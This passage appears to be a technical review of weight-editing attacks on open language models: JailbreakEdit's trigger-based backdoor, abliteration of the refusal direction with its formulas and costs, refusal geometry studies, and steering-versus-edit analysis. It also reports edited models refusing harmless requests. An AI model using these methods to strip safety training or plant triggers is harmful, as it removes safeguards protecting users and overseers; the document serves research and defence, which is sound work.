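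| Unsafe (Llama Guard 3) | 5% | 50% | 72% |
| Mean StrongREJECT score, out of 100 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 47.9 |
| Mean share of a checklist covered | 2.0% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| Completes the requested task | 5% | 2% | 25% |

Before scoring any answers, Ke and colleagues wrote a checklist of what a full answer to each request had to contain. For the last row, a judge model decided whether each answer fulfilled the request, with no information about which edit had produced it.

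JailbreakEdit is the strongest attack in the table by the first measure, but it achieved nothing by the last three. The figures differ because the judges assess different features of the same answers. When asked for a defamatory article about a US president, the model edited with JailbreakEdit replied with a fluent list of programming tutorials. The classifier labelled this a success because it takes only the answer as input, and a list of tutorials looks like a response that follows an instruction. Llama Guard detected nothing unsafe. The answer scored 0 under the StrongREJECT instructions, which count an answer with no content relevant to the request as a refusal.

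Llama Guard's 50% is harder to explain, because a mean StrongREJECT score of 5.0 is too low for half of the answers to contain serious help. In an example from DualEdit, a request for a blog post in favour of killing everyone above a certain age produced a generic guide to writing blog posts. Llama Guard marked the guide unsafe, although it didn't mention killing or age, and its StrongREJECT score was 0. Llama Guard normally classifies the answer together with the request, so a hateful request may be enough to get an answer marked unsafe.

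The 5.0 is an average grade, not a success rate, but it limits how many answers can have been useful. The 100 answers scored 500 points in total, so at most 10 of them can have scored 50 or more. At least 84 of the 94 answers that the classifier accepted, and at least 40 of the 50 that Llama Guard flagged, therefore scored below 50.

An unusually strict judge is an unlikely explanation. The StrongREJECT instructions are to choose the higher grade when in doubt, and the same judge gave DualEdit 47.9 and Ke and colleagues' own edit 77.5. A single DeepSeek model produced the last three rows of the table, so they may share its errors, and Ke and colleagues did not check them against human ratings. They also cut every answer off after 192 tokens, where Chen and colleagues allowed 4,096. Longer answers might have covered more of the checklist, but not by adding more text about programming tutorials.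 Ke and colleagues point out that JailbreakEdit scored below the unedited model on task completion, but the difference, 2 answers against 5, is too small to mean much.

### Other requests and other models

The StrongREJECT score of 5.0 on JailbreakBench is not typical of the retest. Ke and colleagues tested the same edited model on six collections of requests, and this was the lowest score. On 288 requests from StrongREJECT's own collection, the mean was 31.2, against 0.9 for the unedited model, so JailbreakEdit clearly did get some real help out of Llama-3.1-8B.

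On the Do-Anything-Now prompts, Jiang and colleagues reported 75.4% success with this model. Ke and colleagues got 74.9% with the same classifier, so this kind of result is reproducible here. Llama Guard flagged only 40.5% of these answers, and their mean StrongREJECT score was 41.8. The unedited model already had a StrongREJECT score of 27.6 without a trigger, probably because this collection includes milder requests than JailbreakBench. The edit raised apparent compliance by 53 points and the StrongREJECT score by 14.

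Results also varied between models. These are JailbreakEdit's figures on the JailbreakBench requests, together with the change in the edited model's MMLU score when there was no trigger:

| Model | Follows the instruction | Unsafe (Llama Guard 3) | StrongREJECT (unedited model) | MMLU change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 16% | 3.4 (6.1) | −8.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26% | 28% | 11.2 (3.1) | 0.0 |
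| Qwen3-8B | 83% | 69% | 25.0 (4.4) | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 50% | 5.0 (5.5) | −15.8 |

How often a model appears to comply is a poor guide to how useful its answers are here. The classifier counted Llama-3-8B as following the instruction about a quarter as often as Llama-3.1-8B, but Llama-3-8B's answers were more useful. The last column is a better guide. The StrongREJECT score rose above the unedited model's only in the two models that kept their MMLU scores.

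This suggests a second explanation for the useless answers. When a model replies to a request for an article with a list of tutorials, the edit may have damaged its ability to follow the request. The term "safety fallback" implies instead that the refusal training has reasserted itself. Four models are too few to establish this second explanation, and the two measurements come from different conditions, one with the trigger and one without. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute every useless answer to safety training.

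DualEdit had a higher StrongREJECT score than JailbreakEdit on JailbreakBench in all four models, including the two that JailbreakEdit did not damage (38.5 on Llama-3-8B and 56.5 on Qwen3-8B). The classifier, however, ranked JailbreakEdit higher on Qwen3-8B, with 83% against 45% for DualEdit. The StrongREJECT scores are better evidence for DualEdit than its lower fallback rate, because the StrongREJECT judge does not simply search for refusal words. But on the 288 StrongREJECT requests, DualEdit scored slightly below JailbreakEdit on Llama-3-8B (14.1 against 16.4) and about the same on Qwen3-8B.

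Yin and colleagues used the same 288 requests and measured success with the StrongREJECT rubric. JailbreakEdit succeeded on 38.5% of requests with Llama-2-7B, 26.7% with Llama-3-8B and 30.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. The paper also reports the gap between the share of answers that opened with a stock phrase of agreement and the share that succeeded. For Llama-2-7B, about 81% of answers opened with agreement, a gap of 42.6 points. In Qwen2.5-7B the gap was larger before the edit (36.9 points) than after it (22.9), so the edit isn't always the cause.

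Their judge was GPT-4o mini, which Ke and colleagues had tried and dropped because it refused to score some harmful answers. Missing scores can distort a comparison in either direction, depending on how the researchers treat them.

Some of Yin and colleagues' other figures may not come from a new test. They report 58.1%, 52.5% and 68.0% for JailbreakEdit on Llama-2-7B with the Misuse, Do-Not-Answer and Do-Anything-Now prompts. Jiang and colleagues had already published 58.05%, 52.48% and 67.95%. Two separate experiments with different judges are unlikely to agree this closely three times, so these numbers should not count as independent confirmation.

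The two papers differ on Qwen2.5-7B, and the choice of judge seems to matter a great deal there. In Jiang and colleagues' results, scored with the classifier, JailbreakEdit raised the success rate on the three prompt sets by 42 to 51 points over the unedited model. In Yin and colleagues' results, scored with the rubric, it raised the rate by 6 to 19 points. The edited model scored lower under the rubric than under the classifier, while the unedited model scored higher under the rubric on two of the three sets. Each group made its own edit, so the judge may not account for the whole difference.

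### Damage to ordinary ability

Chen and colleagues had found almost no change on MMLU, but Yin and colleagues found much more damage on three other benchmarks. They divided each edited model's score on each benchmark by the unedited model's score, then averaged the three ratios. By this measure, JailbreakEdit retained 70.7% of utility in Llama-2-7B, 70.1% in Llama-3-8B and 69.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. DualEdit retained 95.7%, 95.7% and 86.2% in the same models.

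These averages conceal a very uneven loss. The scores for Llama-3-8B were:

| Benchmark | Unedited | JailbreakEdit | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (how often a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer) | 33.2 | 10.5 | 32% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 52.2 | 48.0 | 92% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 74.6 | 64.6 | 87% |

In each of the other two models, the AlpacaEval score also fell by about two thirds, while scores on the other two benchmarks stayed at 81% to 95% of their original values. Only AlpacaEval measures the overall quality of open-ended answers. This kind of damage might not lower scores on a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU, so Chen and colleagues' result and Yin and colleagues' result for Llama-2-7B may both be right.

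The choice of benchmark can't explain all the disagreements. Ke and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on GSM8K and found a loss of 0.5 points, whereas Yin and colleagues had found a loss of 10. Ke and colleagues used only 200 problems, but a 10-point loss would have meant 20 fewer correct answers, and they observed one fewer. On TruthfulQA they found a gain of 0.2 points, while Yin and colleagues found a loss of 4.2, although the two groups may have scored that test differently. Since the model and the mathematics benchmark are the same, the difference most likely comes from the edit, which each group had to make for itself.

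Reimplementation may also explain why, in Ke and colleagues' results, JailbreakEdit lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 15.8 points, from 65.5% to 49.7%, but did not lower Llama-3-8B's. With 1,000 questions, the drop is far too large to be chance. Yet the two models are closely related and the same size, so it would be surprising if one were inherently so much more fragile. Chen and colleagues had edited neither model. An edit's location and strength have to be chosen, and Ke and colleagues report that DualEdit's published choice of location did not carry over to Llama-3 or Qwen3 models, and chose a new location for each model. If JailbreakEdit's settings carry over equally badly, the 15.8-point drop reflects a poor fit to one model, and an attacker who chose the settings more carefully could avoid much of it.

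Ke and colleagues' scoring of MMLU may also have exaggerated the damage. They checked only which answer letter the model predicted as its next token, and JailbreakEdit is designed to change the first token of a reply. If the edit has some effect even without the trigger, it could disturb the choice of letter more than the underlying knowledge. The results are consistent with this on GSM8K, which requires the model to write out an answer. Llama-3.1-8B lost 4 points, and Qwen3-4B, which lost 8.5 points on MMLU, gained half a point. But Llama-3.1-8B also lost 8.6 points on TruthfulQA, which they scored by letter too, so we can't tell from their tests how much knowledge the model lost.

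The retesters had an interest in rival methods, which gave them a reason to make JailbreakEdit look weak. They could have done so without misreporting anything, by tuning it less carefully than their own edits or by featuring the test on which it did worst. But Ke and colleagues published several results that favour JailbreakEdit, including that it left some models undamaged and that the classifier sometimes ranked it above their own edit. At least in their tests, the finding that stricter judges give JailbreakEdit less credit doesn't depend on tuning, because they applied the different judges to the same answers.

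The damage matters to an attacker who passes the model on to others. Yin and colleagues tested the edited Llama-3-8B on safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. It refused 22.8% of them, compared with 4.0% for the unedited model and 4.4% after DualEdit. The increase is odd for an edit that promotes agreement, and a recipient who asked such questions might notice it without finding the trigger.

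## Removing the refusal direction from the weights

JailbreakEdit makes agreement more likely but leaves the model's tendency to refuse in place, so the model can still refuse later in its reply. An older kind of edit targets that tendency directly. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared the activations of 13 chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a single direction that seemed to control refusal, and they changed the weights so that the model could no longer produce activations along it. They named this edit weight orthogonalisation, but most later work calls it abliteration.

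### The difference between two averages

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They recorded the activation at one layer and one token position, after the end of the request, where the model is about to reply. Then they averaged each set and subtracted:

d = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

This vector, d, is the difference in means, and scaling it to length 1 gives the refusal direction r. As with JailbreakEdit's key, averaging dilutes details specific to any single request, such as its topic. Each layer and position gives its own candidate for d. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate that worked best on a set of requests reserved for this selection, then tested it on others.

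The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of changing the direction. The two sets of prompts differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them, so we can't tell from the averages alone which difference r represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

### Erasing the direction

For an activation x, the number rᵀx measures how much of x lies along r. Subtracting that much of r leaves an activation with nothing along it:

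x′ = x − r rᵀx

With r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), for instance, rᵀx is 2, so x′ is (0.8, −0.6), and rᵀx′ is 0.

Arditi and colleagues first did this while the model ran, at every layer and every token. The same deletion can go into the weights. Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream and t its input. The edited matrix is

W′ = W − r rᵀW

Suppose that the stream x has nothing along r before W writes to it, so that rᵀx = 0. Erasing r after W has written then gives

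(x + Wt) − r rᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − r rᵀx) + (W − r rᵀW)t

= x + W′t

which is exactly what the edited matrix produces without any further erasing. The assumption holds throughout the model because the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream, beginning with the one that turns tokens into vectors. The stream starts with nothing along r, and no later matrix adds any.

The edit to each matrix is rank-one, with u = −r and wᵀ = rᵀW. For an input t, wᵀt is the amount that W would have written along r, and the edit cancels it. Abliteration changes dozens of matrices, while JailbreakEdit changes one. Unlike JailbreakEdit, it inserts nothing and acts on every prompt without a trigger. It requires neither gradients nor examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model below $5.

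Erasing r also differs from subtracting the fixed vector d. Suppose harmful requests average 10 units along r and harmless ones average 2. Subtracting d takes 8 from both, which leaves harmful requests at 2 and pushes harmless ones to −6, where the model's activations rarely lie. Erasing r sets both to 0, which moves harmless requests by only 2. Arditi and colleagues compared the two methods by measuring loss, which rises as the model predicts text less well, on Llama-3-8B's own replies to harmless instructions. The loss was 0.195 before any change, 0.213 with r erased and 0.441 with d subtracted, although both methods bypassed refusals about equally well.

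### Taking it out and putting it in

If r controls refusal, erasing it should stop refusals and adding it should cause them. The unedited models refused almost all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. With r erased, they refused far less often and produced many answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe. On 100 harmless instructions, adding d to the activations made the models refuse more often. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that information on the subject could be dangerous.

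At least one prompt-based jailbreak also seems to act on this direction. In Qwen 1.8B, a seemingly nonsensical string that makes the model comply lowered the activations along r to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. The attention heads that write most strongly along r shifted their attention from the request to the string. Arditi and colleagues studied only one such string in one model.

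To compare abliteration with other jailbreaks, they gave six abliterated models 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier. In the table, GCG is an attack that searches for a separate string to append to each request. For the first three columns of results, each model was run with its default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

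| Model | Unedited | GCG | Abliterated | Abliterated, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 34.5% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 36.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | not reported | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Someone who runs a private copy can leave the system prompt out, so the last column is the relevant one for that person. (The 79.9% is not comparable with JailbreakEdit's 62.9% on Llama-2-7B, because the requests and the judge differ.)

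Llama 2 seems to respond more to system prompts generally, which would explain the gap between its last two columns. Its default system prompt has long instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave the Llama 2 prompt to the abliterated Qwen 7B and 14B, the success rates were still 75.5% and 78.0%. Across 12 different system prompts, the success rate averaged 30.0% for Llama-2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points).

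The idea that refusal depends on a single direction, r, doesn't easily explain why a system prompt brings the success rate on Llama-2 70B down to 4.4%. Arditi and colleagues computed r from prompts formatted without a system prompt, so r may miss something that a system prompt activates. Or the model may be following an instruction to decline, much as it would follow any other instruction.

Removing refusal also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. When a user asked the abliterated Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, its response began with an offer to help but went on to explain that the Earth is round.

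### Effects on other abilities

The edit did little damage on most benchmarks. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU before the edit and 79.8% after it, and most changes in the other models were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions were Yi 34B, which lost a little over a point on two tests, and Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

TruthfulQA scores, however, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. This benchmark includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, such as why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unedited Llama-3 8B disputed that premise, while the abliterated version suggested motives for the secrecy. The direction may therefore help a model correct users as well as refuse requests.

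Not every version of the edit has the "minimal effect on other capabilities" that Arditi and colleagues describe in their abstract. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared publicly available abliteration tools on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The change in GSM8K scores ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81, depending on the tool and the model.

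Tests of ability can also miss a change in how a model makes decisions. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two open-weight models and an abliterated copy of each make weekly predictions of whether Polish shares would rise or fall, 21,600 predictions in all. The unedited models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove. The abliterated Gemma 4 predicted a rise 12.2 points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen3 7.4 points more often. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. None of the models showed any skill at the task. Both abliterated copies came from the same public uploader, so that uploader's procedure, rather than abliteration in general, may have caused the shift.

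### Is there only one direction?

Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof, which shows that each model has a direction with these effects but leaves open whether it has others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient search to look for others. Their search favours a direction if erasing it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and if adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, erasing the directions it found worked about as well as erasing the difference-in-means direction, and did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average.

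Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of sums λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, where the vectors b₁, b₂, … are at right angles to each other, no λ is negative and at least one is positive. The researchers report such cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. But when they drew 256 directions from each cone, the worst of them performed much worse as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

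Erasing either of two directions at right angles can remove refusal, possibly because later layers link them. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means. When they erased it, the activations in later layers also contained less of the difference-in-means direction. Erasing the difference-in-means direction likewise reduced the other direction in later layers. Directions that look unrelated at one layer can still belong to the same process.

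They therefore set a stricter condition that erasing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several directions met this condition, and erasing any one of them produced more jailbreaks than erasing a random vector, though the directions found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more together worked better than erasing the difference in means.

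This is the paper's best evidence for separate mechanisms, but the search fitted all the directions to the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They had also used the difference in means to help produce those answers. A search like this may also find vectors that disrupt refusal but normally play no part in it. To check, they searched for strings that suppress one of the independent directions when appended to a prompt. The strings jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as erasing that direction did. But the search for strings also rewarded agreement directly, so suppressing the direction may have contributed little to their success.

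Many different directions in the cones each remove refusal across JailbreakBench's ten categories of harm, so an edit doesn't have to find one exact vector to work on many topics. This suggests that having several refusal mechanisms hinders abliteration less than it might, even though an edit that removed one mechanism would leave the rest.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, addressed the ambiguity in the name "refusal direction" by separating harmfulness from refusal. They included harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, and compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the request, activations for harmful requests lay close together whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's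 turn, those for refused requests lay close together, whether the requests were harmful or harmless. The difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first point gives a harmfulness direction. They report that in Llama 2 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two have different effects. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the right answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at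 "No". This suggests that the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request and the refusal direction only makes words of refusal more likely.

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, so the test may undermine the claim that the second direction controls refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction's effect may be shallow, pushing the model towards words of refusal whose meaning depends on the context.

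In the same post, they report that harmfulness directions may vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. This is the most direct explanation of why one edit can remove refusals on many topics. A model may represent fraud and weapons differently, but if both representations lead to refusal through a shared later step, removing that step affects both. In the most extreme case, Kazemi and colleagues switch refusal off at a single neuron. The difference between the two stages is only partial, though, because *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) finds that the directions for many kinds of harm also share a small space with one dominant direction.

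On this account, a model could stop refusing and still represent harmfulness internally. Zhao and colleagues found this in models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, and *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found something similar in unedited models. In some less widely used languages, a simple classifier could still detect harmfulness from a model's activations although the model complied. As a defence, *HARC* (2026) trains models to couple the two directions.

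The shared step also extends across languages, within limits. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tests whether erasing a direction computed from English requests stops refusals in other languages, and the reverse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, writes that the earlier paper reported near-perfect transfer but included only one truly low-resource language, Yoruba. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one Qwen2.5 model. Directions transferred broadly when they came from languages in which safety training at least partly works. Directions from languages in which it largely fails did not reliably change refusal in any language.

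### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction, as a difference in means, for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy. The others covered requests that lack necessary information, requests for something the model can't do, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that it refuses by mistake. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlap but are far from identical.

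Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations on 200 requests, half of which the unedited models refused. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for both harmful and harmless requests. They conclude that all the directions work like a single control knob for refusal and differ mainly in how the refusal is worded. Some produce moral objections, while others make the model say that it has no body or briefly express confusion.

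Rates this high are weak evidence that the directions are equivalent, because they leave little room for differences. Joad and colleagues report a similar pattern at lower strengths, though some of the directions unrelated to safety took effect slightly more gradually. One clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which had almost no effect, with refusal rates of 50% on harmful requests and 47% on harmless ones.

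The directions were much less interchangeable when Joad and colleagues erased them. These are the shares of refusals of harmful requests that turned into non-refusals:

| Direction erased | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal (range over 11) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Erasing the general safety direction stopped only 1.8% of these refusals in Gemma, yet the paper also states that erasing it made safety refusals collapse. Something besides geometry may explain some of the low figures for individual kinds of refusal.

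To explain the overall pattern, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma and Llama, they found a small set of features shared across kinds of refusal, and many others that belong to only one or a few kinds.

A simple calculation shows how such a structure could produce these results. Suppose each kind's direction is the sum of a shared part c and a specific part, and that all these parts are equally long and at right angles to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Adding any of the directions adds some of c, which could be enough to cause refusal. Erasing one kind's direction removes only half of c from another kind's activations, while erasing the average of all 11 directions, in which the shared part dominates,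 removes c completely.

Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from several collections, so their direction probably consists largely of what those requests share.

Two papers from later in 2026 also separate safety from other reasons to refuse. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that one direction is enough to cause and suppress refusals that come from safety training, but that refusals in general contexts have a substantially different geometry. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding a direction specific to missing knowledge makes a model cite its uncertainty more often, and adding one specific to safety makes it cite safety. The claim that a single direction controls refusal is therefore easier to defend for safety refusals than for refusals in general.

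### Does it still work on newer models?

Arditi and colleagues warned that their finding might not extend to larger or later models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, no single direction removes refusal on a varied set of new requests.

Newer models are not consistently harder to edit this way, however. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared an older and a newer release in five pairs of models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, using 972 harmful requests. After edits based on refusal directions, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it. Only the increase in the OLMo pair clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. The increase in the Gemma pair came from a set of requests for malicious code, and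 on the public test sets the newer release refused less often than the older one. One edit of the newer Gemma model made it refuse more often than it had before the edit.

A newer model may resist the edit for reasons other than refusal being spread over more directions. Young points out that later layers may compensate for the deletion, and that in some architectures part of the erased direction still reaches the residual stream. Developers can also train a model to keep refusing after the direction is removed. Young gave every model the same limited search for an edit, so an attacker who searched longer might remove more of the remaining refusals.

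## From activation steering to a permanent edit

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs. In its simplest form, it adds a fixed vector to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. Arditi and colleagues first erased the refusal direction while the model ran, then rewrote the weights to the same effect. JailbreakEdit adds a vector, as simple steering does, so both kinds of edit can be understood as steering stored in the weights. But a vector that works at run time doesn't always work as an edit.

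### Steering with a variable strength

Let W be a matrix, x its input, v a steering vector and m the strength of the steering. Steering the output of W gives

Wx + mv

so every input receives the same amount of v. A rank-one edit gives

Wx + u(wᵀx)

which is steering with the vector u at a strength, wᵀx, that depends on the input. If wᵀx is negative, the edit pushes the activation the opposite way.

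*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes steering and weight editing with one formula. Many layers compute Wx + b, where the bias b is a fixed vector that the layer adds to every output. Steering amounts to changing b, while a low-rank edit changes W. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) also connects steering vectors with ROME's matrix edits. It combines the temporary changes that a prompt makes at each token into one lasting change to the weights.

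A fixed steering vector can also become a permanent edit. Arditi and colleagues note that subtracting the difference in means, d, is equivalent to changing one bias, although it disturbs harmless replies more than erasing the direction does.

JailbreakEdit and abliteration both have the form Wx + u(wᵀx), with the jailbreak vector and −r respectively as u, but they differ in most other respects:

| | Fixed steering vector | JailbreakEdit | Abliteration |
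|---|---|---|---|
| Where the vector comes from | averaging or optimisation | optimisation for agreeing openings | difference between average activations |
| Which inputs it affects | all, by the same amount | mainly those with the trigger | all, in proportion to what each matrix would write along r |
| Adds or removes | adds (or subtracts a fixed amount) | adds | removes |
| Matrices changed | none | one | all that write to the residual stream |

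### What an edit to one matrix can reproduce

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when steering can replace a change to the weights. They considered small changes to the kind of MLP that Llama and Qwen models use. Steering the MLP's input alters its output in the same way as changing its first two matrices, but it can't reproduce a change to the last matrix, the one JailbreakEdit edits. Steering the MLP's output can reproduce that change, as long as the added vector can depend on the input.

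A weight edit matches steering less completely when the steering acts on the whole residual stream. Suppose a layer returns x + F(x), where x is a single number and F(x), the MLP's output, is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The layer returns 2 for an input of 1, and −1 for an input of −1. Editing the MLP's last matrix can multiply F(x) by some number, while steering of the kind Adila and colleagues studied can multiply the sum x + F(x). For an input of −1, F(x) is 0, so the steering can change the layer's output but the edit can't.

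- To turn the 2 into 4 and keep the −1, we can multiply F(x) by 3. Doubling the sum would also turn −1 into −2.
- To turn the −1 into −2 and keep the 2, we need both changes: remove F(x) and double the sum. Neither is enough alone.

In Adila and colleagues' tests on ordinary tasks, training both kinds of change together did up to 3.8% better than either alone.

The example also helps explain why abliteration has to change so many matrices. Erasing r from the residual stream also removes what earlier layers wrote along r, whereas an edit to one MLP can remove only that MLP's contribution. Adding a fixed vector to the MLP's output has the same result as adding it to the stream just after the MLP, so editing one matrix is enough, provided that wᵀx has the right value at the right tokens.

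### The cost of a stronger push

Xu and colleagues compared how steering vectors and weight changes behave as their strength increases. For each prompt, they took two matched answers, one showing a chosen trait, such as power-seeking, and one showing its opposite. They measured preference for the trait by the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. They measured utility, meaning how likely the model was to give a proper answer of either kind, by the sum of those probabilities.

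Suppose a model gives the answer with the trait with probability 0.1 and the opposite answer with probability 0.3, and a change to the model makes these 0.15 and 0.05. The ratio between them goes from 1:3 to 3:1, but their sum falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the model gives some other response 80% of the time instead of 60%.

All the methods produced similar curves in a Gemma 2 model and a Qwen2.5 model. Preference rose steadily with strength and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and declined as strength grew. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a strong push moving activations out of the region that the later layers learned to handle. Curves based on this idea fit the data closely, but the researchers assumed that the region exists and did not map it.

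They did not test jailbreaks, but in one of their examples of low utility, a request for a restaurant review produces a script for collecting restaurant data. This is much like the programming tutorials that JailbreakEdit got from Llama-3.1-8B. Too strong a push could explain such answers.

### Averaging or optimising

Averaging requires only two sets of prompts and the model's activations on each. When Yin and colleagues varied the number of prompts used to compute their averaged vector, results were already stable with 16.

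Optimisation also requires gradients and a target, such as the agreeing openings used in JailbreakEdit. Wollschläger and colleagues used longer targets, which included the model's normal replies to harmless requests. Subtracting their optimised directions worked better on average than subtracting directions found by averaging, although they had not optimised for subtraction. In many models, especially those in the Qwen2.5 family, most of the candidate directions found by averaging disturbed replies to harmless requests too much to be usable.

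Optimised vectors are not always better, however. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that look harmful. One of their vectors was a difference in means, and another was optimised to make compliant replies more likely. Both used examples of harmful requests with refusals, so that the models would keep refusing harmful requests. On requests from the collection used to find the vectors, the difference-in-means vector increased compliance more in all four models. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the optimised vector also lowered the MMLU score by 29 percentage points, compared with 3 for the difference-in-means vector.

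The two papers used different tasks and models, but the difference in their objectives could also explain the results. Wollschläger and colleagues penalised changes to harmless replies, while the vector that did badly for Goyal and Daumé was optimised only for the likelihood of given replies. JailbreakEdit's objective rewards only agreeing openings, so it is closer to the one Goyal and Daumé used for that vector.

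Even the averaged vector had an effect that an ordinary safety test would miss. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered the share of safe answers to plain harmful requests only from 97% to 93%. When Goyal and Daumé put jailbreak prompts in front of the same requests, the vector lowered the share from 55% to 27%.

### Why the opening words can lead to a different vector

An optimiser rewarded when a model's reply opens with agreement can achieve this in at least two ways, and the objective rewards both equally. It can weaken whatever makes the model refuse, or it can directly make the opening words more likely and leave the cause of refusal in place.

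A toy model with two numbers illustrates this. Let a be the strength of refusal in an activation and b a direct push towards agreeing words, and suppose that

log-odds of an agreeing opening = 1 + 3b − a

Harmless requests have a = 0 and b = 0, so their log-odds are 1. Harmful requests have a = 4 and b = 0, so theirs are −3. Here are two vectors that raise the harmful requests to the same log-odds as the harmless ones:

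1. Averaging gives the difference between the two groups. Moving harmful requests to the harmless average means adding (−4, 0), which removes refusal completely.
2. Optimisation follows the steepest increase in the log-odds, which is in the direction (−1, 3). Adding (−0.4, 1.2) is enough, because 1 + 3.6 − 3.6 = 1. But a is still 3.6, so nine tenths of the refusal signal remains.

If b affects only the opening and the rest of the reply depends on a, the second vector produces a safety fallback. It is also shorter than the first, so a penalty on the vector's length would favour it. Real activations have thousands of entries, and the two methods could still find similar vectors in a real model, but JailbreakEdit's objective does not ensure that they do.

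Averaging activations close to the output can also produce a direction that just represents particular words, so Arditi and colleagues excluded candidates from the last layers. Their abliterated Llama-3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when asked to repeat one, so the edit had not just blocked the phrase. They also examined four base models, which do not refuse harmful requests by default. In these models, the direction found in the corresponding chat model was already much more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Safety training therefore seems to connect refusal to a distinction that the model has already learned.

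### SteerEdit: an averaged vector with a trigger

Yin and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method they call SteerEdit. They calculate a steering vector the same way as the refusal direction but with the opposite sign, write it into the weights, and tie it to a trigger, as in JailbreakEdit.

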